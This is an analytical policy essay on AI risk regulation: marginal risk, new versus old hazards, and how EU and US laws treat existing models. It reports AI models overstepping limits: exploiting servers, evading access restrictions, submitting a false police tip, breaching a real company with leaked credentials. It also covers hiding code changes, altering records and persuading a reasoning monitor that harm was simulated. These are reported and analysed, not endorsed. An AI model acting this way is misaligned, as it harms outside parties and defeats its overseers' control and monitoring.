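For that kind of failure, developers need something closer to the NIH's mouse experiment. To learn how easily harmful aims arise, Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, and it found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle harmful aims. But it ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models and says Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limits how far the results apply. By contrast, the NIH scientists could rely on their results for years because other laboratories kept using the same strain of bacteria.

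## Whether frontier AI is a new source of old hazards or a new kind of hazard

Critics who say that strict rules cause deaths assume that the new product would replace something more dangerous. Peter Huber's substitution argument therefore applies to AI only if two conditions hold. First, the harm must already occur from other causes, which would make AI a new source of an old hazard rather than a new kind of hazard. Second, the AI system must replace something that causes the harm. Lung cancer already occurs, so a new cigarette that appealed only to people who had never smoked would meet the first condition, but it would fail the second because its buyers would not be giving up anything more dangerous.

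Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier AI both amplifies existing risks and brings new challenges, so one answer for the whole technology is unlikely to be right. For four of the hazards that worry people most, the answers are roughly these:

| Hazard | Does the harm already occur without AI? | Does AI replace a cause of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Rarely, except when defenders use it |
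| Biological misuse | Yes, though attacks have been rare and small | No |
| Accidents in automated systems | Yes | Often |
| Loss of human control | Only in minor forms | Only in minor forms |

### Measuring what a model adds

Where a harm already occurs, the useful number is the marginal risk, meaning the risk an AI model adds beyond what people could do without it. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk if a library book gives the same explanation.

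Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a method for judging open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. The analyst first specifies the threat, such as criminals using a model to write fraudulent emails, then establishes how much of this fraud happens without open models and which defenses, such as spam filters, already exist. Next, the analyst presents evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to published research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and found too little evidence to determine how much risk open models added.

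Governments quickly took up the idea of marginal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised policymakers to focus on it and gave search engines as an example of an older technology to compare with AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) proposed the heaviest testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well behind. It also said that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

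Koessler and colleagues point out that the added risk has to be an absolute number, because a percentage can mislead. Heart disease kills about 9 million people a year, so a 5 per cent increase would mean roughly 450,000 more deaths. A 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks would mean less than one more death a year.

### Cyberattacks

Criminals and spies were breaking into computers long before chatbots existed, so the risk with AI can be compared to a baseline without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes this comparison for scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business. It represents each attack as a network of linked probabilities, which it estimates first for attackers who make no significant use of AI and then for attackers who all use it fully. The difference in risk between the two cases is the marginal risk from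 AI. Since many real attackers don't yet use AI fully, this difference probably overstates what AI adds today.

Evidence in this field quickly becomes outdated. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that none of the models tested had crossed even the lab's early-warning line for cyber offence. Two months later, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that its Claude model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported login details that did not work.

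Those figures measure the labour the attackers saved, and a government can usually hire more hackers. The marginal risk from small criminal groups is probably larger, because a lack of staff may be all that now stops them from attacking more people.

By 2026 some models could carry out cyberattacks without human help. In the most serious security-test incident that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The model was running without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's released products, so the incident is better evidence of what such a model can do than of what a customer could get it to do.

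On the second test, an attacker who switches to AI only replaces human effort, which makes the victim no safer, so denying him the model would not prolong a worse kind of hacking. Huber's argument does apply to defenders, because a rule that kept AI from the people who maintain software would leave old flaws in place for attackers to find. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 genuine flaws. The same model can help both attackers and defenders, so a developer might do best to give it to defenders some months before anyone else.

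### Biological misuse

Biological attacks have happened, but none has come close to the scale feared from AI. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so harm on that scale is familiar even though no terrorist has caused it.

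In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. The groups were small, with around ten people each, and participants only had to write a plan. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need stronger protection, so it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

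The research group Active Site ran a larger trial that summer, in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks, 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

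The trials' results are compatible, since a model may help novices plan an experiment without giving them the practical skill to carry it out. But the second trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests, because its range includes both no help and more than a doubling, and models have improved a great deal since. Even the middle estimate could matter. If the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people were one in 1,000, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and making such a pandemic 1.4 times as likely would add 4,000.

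Nothing here meets the second test. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon is using it in place of a textbook or a search engine, and neither of those was causing deaths. Strict safeguards against this kind of help can be too expensive or too inconvenient for legitimate biologists, but they don't keep a more dangerous product in use.

### Accidents in automated systems

Huber's argument fits driverless cars closely. Human drivers are involved in crashes that kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, and a driverless taxi replaces a human driver on every trip. In 2025, researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of its trips with human driving in the same places. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury.

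This was the company's own study, and it could show very little about deaths. The American road death rate is roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance studied. The difference in injuries, however, is so large that a regulator who kept the cars off the road until they were almost perfect would probably cause injuries.

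Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West reject this kind of comparison. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI, they argue that AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from people. They would therefore hold it to the standards for other safety-critical machines rather than accept average human performance as the limit. Waymo's cars failed differently from human drivers in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Human drivers make many different mistakes at dark traffic lights, but many of Waymo's cars made the same one, stopping at junctions at about the same time, and the company had to suspend the service.

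That is a good reason to count rare failures of a whole fleet as well as ordinary crashes, but a weaker reason to stop comparing driverless cars with human drivers. If driverless cars prevented 10,000 deaths a year but a software fault killed 1,000 people once a decade, replacing human drivers would still save 99,000 lives over the decade. Khlaaf and West's argument is stronger for weapons and power grids, where a machine's worst error could do far more harm than any one person's.

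A strict limit on the chance of catastrophe would not affect most of the AI systems for which the substitution argument works best. It would hardly affect a self-driving taxi, for example, because a taxi can't cause a catastrophe.

### When the baseline moves

Estimates of marginal risk depend on what counts as already available, and this weakness becomes more serious as developers release more models. The obvious baseline for the first chatbots was the internet. A developer releasing a model today could choose the internet, its own previous model or a rival's latest one.

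Suppose that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack was one in 1,000 before AI. Every developer follows a rule that a new model may raise the risk by no more than 10 per cent above its level with all the existing models in use. After 24 releases, which might take two years, the risk is

0.001 × 1.1<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.0098,

or nearly one in 100. Every release complied with the rule, yet the total grew almost tenfold, and the last release alone added nearly as much risk as there had been before AI. If the developers had kept the original baseline, the second release would already have broken the limit.

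*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. Koessler and colleagues add that the problem gets worse if companies also count the models they expect from rivals in that baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

Some safety policies allow for this kind of reasoning. In its April 2025 policy update, OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Stelling and colleagues concluded that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. They also found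 that companies had sometimes weakened commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only if it confirmed what the rival had done, publicly admitted the change, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the most careless company, but how careful it has to be still depends on the most careless company. The condition about overall risk is another marginal test, which each small step could pass.

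A respectable argument for letting the baseline move applies to open-weight models. If anyone can download a dangerous model and nobody can recall it, a second company that withholds a similar model gives up its benefits and protects almost nobody. But a closed model runs on its owner's computers. The owner can withdraw it, or a government can order the owner to, so other companies have no good reason to treat its risk as permanent.

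Marginal risk is a sound measure of what one more release would change. It can't show how much risk society should accept from all the models together, so a regulator also needs a limit on the total. A moving baseline also can't support the complaint about new-risk bias, because that complaint depends on AI being safer than the older things it replaces, and a moving baseline only shows whether a new model is worse than other recent AI.

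### Models that act without permission

Some hazards have no pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates most risks by first working out how often the harm happens without language models, but notes that this step doesn't apply to loss of control. Koessler and colleagues likewise distinguish cyberattacks, which AI makes worse, from a "rogue AI", which would be a new risk.

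People have been losing control of software in minor ways for decades. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program meant to spread quietly between computers. A design mistake made it copy itself far more than he intended, and it disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris's program followed fixed instructions, whereas a current AI model works out its own way to complete a task and may take steps that nobody told it to take.

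Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

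In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later.

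The harm is an old one, since people often send false tips to the police. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", and it attributed most of them to persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. That is quite different from a model pursuing plans of its own. The cases do show that models can act against real institutions without being asked, and that it can take months for anyone to notice. They don't show how often this happens, because a collection of examples doesn't include the total number of times the models were used, and they are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

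In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The conditions were unusual because the institute was asking the model to hack and the usual safeguards were off.

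Anthropic first said that the models in its own four incidents attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after studying the incidents further, it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. It had rerun parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent.

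Anthropic nonetheless concluded that this was not a new kind of misalignment. Each model was pursuing the task it had been given, and the company found no hidden aims, no cooperation between models and no attempt to escape oversight. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had reached real systems during safety tests.

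Evidence that models act on aims of their own comes mainly from simulations. In one set of case studies, Anthropic describes models going against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to steer a human colleague. The models altered records, hid changes to code and mislabelled transcripts. Researchers design such scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but not that it is common.

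An AI agent that does office work replaces an employee who might also cut corners or lie. For small failures like these, a company could compare the two, much as Waymo compared its cars with human drivers. No such comparison is possible for the failure people fear most, which is an AI taking permanent control away from everyone else. No employee could do that, so a safer AI would not be replacing an existing danger of that kind.

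### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the marginal risk method, doubt that AI needs a category of its own. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

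This slowness is central to their case about safety. Nobody gives a new system control of something important until it has worked well on less important tasks, so if a system badly misread its instructions, the problem would appear while the stakes were low. They also think people can control a machine without giving it perfect values. Engineers already limit what software can do, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that shut it down.

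They think misuse is often easier to stop outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but a mail filter can detect a link to a fake bank. They would spend more on such defences and less on keeping AI in a few hands, which they fear would create a single point of failure. They also think estimates of the chance of extinction have no sound basis.

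The opposing case, as Stelling and colleagues explain, is that older industries became safe by learning gradually from accidents, and AI may not allow that. Some AI accidents could be irreversible or global, AI's abilities can improve faster than the safeguards, and companies under competitive pressure may not wait for them to catch up. Unlike a faulty boiler, AI could also undermine the methods for managing it, by hiding a dangerous ability during a test or getting around a restriction afterwards.

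Some evidence now supports that last point. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Other monitors that can block an action as it happens caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic also believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test systems had been properly cut off from the internet.

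So ordinary engineering would have been enough in these cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But their argument that trust grows step by step assumes that a bad system fails visibly while the stakes are low, and a system capable of concealment might not. The argument also fits customers better than developers. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a model, but the company that built it uses it at once, and several of these incidents happened before the models were on sale, during runs of 10 to 34 hours. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. That may well have been right, but its tests before release did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as it found in 2026.

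Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, take a middle position. They agree that general-purpose models differ from earlier AI, because a model with no particular task is hard to test against any standard. But they would regulate particular uses, since rules for models in general tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This approach would work well for hiring software or medical advice, but it would do little about a model that breaks into outside computers during a test, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

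On the evidence so far, AI has mostly been a new source of old harms, while the catastrophe that would justify the very lowest limits would be a new kind of hazard that nobody has observed. Premise 4 of the objection, that a strict AI tolerance is one more case of new-risk bias, is therefore reasonable for the old harms but weak for the catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that such a catastrophe is very unlikely. If so, their argument gives no reason to raise the strict limit, and the right response is to show that AI meets it.

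### What a delay could cost

In the consequences version of the objection, every death that AI might prevent can count, even if AI doesn't replace an existing cause of the kinds of disaster it might bring about. Medicine is the best case for this version. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop a drug for a deadly lung disease. The drug improved patients' breathing in a 71-person trial published in 2025, but the trial was too small to show whether it helps them live longer.

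Neither of these needed a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A limit on catastrophic risk would affect them only if a legislature wrote it so broadly that the maker of a screening tool had to prove the tool could not cause a catastrophe. The benefits at stake are those that require the most capable general models, such as systems that could run much of medical research by themselves.

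Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a system would prevent a million deaths a year, and that releasing it now would carry a one in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. A year of safety work would cut that chance to one in 10,000, and a second year to one in 100,000.

| Delay | Expected deaths avoided | Deaths from waiting | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 7.2 million | 1 million | Yes |
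| Second year | 720,000 | 1 million | No |

Waiting one year is clearly justified, but waiting a second year is not. Yet the risk after one year is still 10,000 times one in 100 million, the looser end of Stuart Russell's range. This is probably the best argument against the strictest limits. It doesn't depend on whether AI is new, but it works only for someone who doesn't count future generations.

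The answer also depends on how much harm a delay does. A new drug typically needs years of trials in patients, and an AI system that designs it in a week doesn't make those patients respond any sooner. If trials and hospitals limit the pace of medicine, a model that arrives a year late may delay cures by only a few months. In the example, if delay led to 500,000 deaths a year, the second year of delay would be worthwhile too.

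The argument that AI will spread slowly is hard to combine with the argument that strict limits would delay large benefits. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, catastrophe is less likely, but people also lose less by waiting. If AI could soon abolish most disease, as Bostrom hopes, they lose a great deal by waiting, but a system that powerful could also do the most damage if its developers lost control of it.

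Governments can be cautious while giving up fewer of AI's benefits, without accepting more risk. A developer could give vetted laboratories access to biological capabilities that it blocks for everyone else, or let a hospital use a powerful model on a network with no outside connection. These arrangements would preserve much of the medical benefit but would not help if the model were too dangerous to run at all.

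## How AI laws treat models already in use

A legislature that sets new rules for AI must decide how to treat systems that companies already sell. The US Congress faced the same decision about coal plants in 1977 and exempted existing ones, which helped keep old, dirty boilers running for decades. The European Union's AI Act includes an exemption for existing systems, while American laws on the most capable models mostly do not.

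### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets demanding requirements for systems it classes as "high-risk". Some stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others are built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements.

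The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. These duties will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Under the amended *Article 111*, a system already on the market by its start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

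The exemption covers a whole type and model of system. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software by 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that software to new customers indefinitely without extra certification, as long as the design doesn't change. This is more generous than the exemption for coal plants, which let a power company keep an exempt boiler but not build more like it.

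The Act's outright bans also apply to systems already in use. One of them, a new ban that applies from 2 December 2026, covers systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The Act gives developers of existing general-purpose models, which people fear might cause a catastrophe, only extra time to comply. Its rules for these models started on 2 August 2025, and developers that had released a model before then have until 2 August 2027. The permanent exemption therefore applies mostly to systems that risk old harms, such as unfair hiring, rather than to the models that might cause a new kind of harm. The fixed deadline also removes much of the incentive to keep an old model running just to avoid the rules.

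Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) pointed out that it is unclear whether this temporary exemption still applies when a company adapts an exempt model and releases the new version after August 2025. The law firm thought it should, since it would be "farcical" for a small adjustment to create duties that the whole original model did not have. That is reasonable for small adjustments, but if every new version inherited the exemption, a developer could improve an old model a great deal without complying until August 2027. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly settle the matter. Under them, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

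### How the delay widened the exemption

The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The 16-month delay gave companies more time to release systems that may never have to comply. The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were available, but the Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates.

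Before the final vote, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" in an interview for Soares's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026). He warned that the delay would encourage companies to release products early, especially riskier systems, because these face the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that hiring software released before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by civil society groups, made a similar criticism and argued that the EU should have helped companies comply on time instead. Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

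The critics are right that companies have an incentive to release systems before the deadline, but they offered no evidence of how many would do so. Their complaint also applies partly to the original Act, which already exempted existing systems, so companies could have rushed to beat its August 2026 date in the same way.

The EU could have postponed the duties without widening the exemption by keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems and requiring everything released later to comply once the duties began. Companies might have objected that they couldn't design products to meet standards that did not yet exist. That would be a good reason to give them a year or two to adapt, but not to exempt their products permanently.

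### Duties on models and duties on developers

American laws on frontier AI put most duties on the developer, regardless of how old its models are. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. The federal FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. All four cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

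California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. A model released before 2026 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it.

The law's other main duties don't depend on a model's age. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that applies to its frontier models. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and killed somebody, the developer would have to report the incident even if the model was two years old.

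The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, describes a similar pattern in New York and Illinois. The main duties are:

| Duty | Covers old, unmodified models? | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a model at release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
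| Report of a serious incident | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Registration or ownership filing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers old models most fully. A large developer would need an up-to-date registration to operate any frontier model, and its framework would have to apply to all its frontier models. The bill also defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so regulators could learn from minor failures of old models as well as from disasters.

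These laws treat old and new models fairly equally, partly because they require little of either. None of them sets a numerical limit on a model's risk. But in practice, developers are likely to examine new models more closely, since a framework must explain how they use risk assessments to decide whether to release a model. They don't have to make that decision again for a model already on sale.

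### What counts as a modification

Whether a modified model needs a release report depends on what counts as a substantial modification. California largely lets the developer decide, but its framework must explain how it does so. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same arrangement in New York. A developer could therefore avoid reports by defining the term narrowly, though it would have to do so publicly.

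The FRONTIER Act would define a modification as any significant change to a model's deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes) and releasing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. This definition suits AI because an old model can become more dangerous without further training. For example, a model that could only answer questions poses different risks once its developer lets it browse the web and run programs.

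The computing threshold also exempts many old models, even though it isn't based on age. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is a fifth of the American threshold but twice the EU's threshold for extra duties. California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

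The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Each increase could exempt some older models that were still in use. Officials would have to choose a threshold that still covered the models posing a catastrophic risk, so they couldn't knowingly exempt a dangerous one. But if better training methods made smaller models dangerous, officials couldn't extend the rules to them.

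Companies that keep an old model running may also have no duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York a company that only hosts or builds on another developer's model doesn't count as a frontier developer. California's definition seems to cover only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Someone who downloaded an old model and removed its safeguards with a little more training would fall outside both laws.

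### Federal powers to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover a model's development, release to customers or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

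In Huber's terms this is an exorcist's power, and it would apply equally to old and new models. It avoids new-risk bias because the government must prove the danger in both cases, an advantage that old chemicals had under American law. The asbestos case shows how hard proving danger can be. The bill would make it easier by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

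A bill being negotiated in the Senate might treat new models more strictly than those already in use. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September, so it is unclear whether the government could also withdraw models already on sale. If it could only block releases, an old model might stay in use while the government kept out a new one that was no more dangerous.

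### Keeping an exempt system or replacing it

To see how the EU's exemption could affect a developer, suppose a company has sold a hiring system since 2026 and could replace it at the start of 2028. Suppose also that complying with the Act would cost $2 million a year.

| Option | Profit in 2028 | Good applicants wrongly rejected each year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the exempt system | $8 million | 1,000 |
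| Replace it, if there were no rules | $9 million | 800 |
| Replace it and comply | $7 million | 300 |

The company would replace the old system immediately if there were no rules, but under the rules it keeps the system until the system's yearly profit falls to $7 million, which takes four years if profit falls by $250,000 a year. Over those four years, the old system wrongly rejects 800 more people than the replacement the company would have used without the rules. The compliant replacement then wrongly rejects 500 fewer people a year than that replacement would have, so it takes about 19 more months to offset the extra rejections.

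If better rivals cut the old system's profit by $3 million a year, the company replaces it after one year. That delay causes 200 extra rejections, and the compliant replacement offsets them in about five months. The company would have no incentive to keep the old system if the rules applied to it too, because its profit in 2028 would then be only $6 million.

The exemption could also discourage repairs. Suppose a cheap change would reduce the old system's wrongful rejections from 1,000 to 600. If regulators considered it a significant design change, the company would have to spend $2 million a year on compliance, so it might not make the change. Detroit Edison faced a similar choice when it wanted to fit better turbine blades. The EU's wording adds to the uncertainty. The article ends the exemption only after significant changes, but the recital that explains the exemption, which is not binding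 by itself, protects a system whose design "remains unchanged".

A company may not be able to keep its product unchanged. Many AI products run on another company's general-purpose model, and when that company retires the model, the product has to switch to a new one. Regulators could well treat the switch as a significant change, so the exemption is likely to last longest for products that run on the seller's own model or one the seller has downloaded.

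### How far the comparison with coal plants holds

Frontier models usually have short commercial lives. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, whereas many exempt coal boilers ran for decades. Congress wrongly expected those boilers to close fairly soon, so predictions that old AI models will soon disappear may also be wrong. But customers can usually see that a newer AI model does more, whereas a coal plant's electricity is the same as its competitors'. It is therefore expensive for a developer to keep selling an old model just to save on compliance.

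But customers don't always prefer the newer model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it said was less inclined to flatter users. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. Specialised products may last much longer than chatbots, because an employer or hospital that changes its software has to retrain staff and move its records. The comparison with coal plants is therefore stronger for the EU's high-risk systems than for frontier models.

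Old coal plants were also dirtier than new ones, while older AI models are usually less capable and so less useful to an attacker. A lighter rule for a weaker model may reflect its lower risk, though a weaker model can be more dangerous if its safeguards are worse. Suppose an old model is capable of 10 per cent of the harmful tasks people request and agrees to half of all such requests, while a new model is capable of 40 per cent but agrees to only one request in twenty. If each model refuses tasks it can do as often as tasks it can't, the old one would carry out 5 per cent of the harmful requests and the new one 2 per cent.

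Older models sometimes behave worse than newer ones. In Anthropic's simulated version of the British hacking test, Mythos 5 was far more willing to take a severely harmful action than two newer models. A strict limit on new models only could leave a model like Mythos 5 in use while excluding a safer successor, as Huber would have predicted. Applying the same limit to both would avoid this without accepting more risk.

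Equal treatment of old and new models is much harder to achieve once a developer has released a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, so ending the model's exemption would not make them safer. Such a model needs to be examined before its release. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by treating the release of weights as a substantial modification, which would require a new report even for an old model. But the developer could publish that report on the same day as the weights, too late for anyone to act on the findings.
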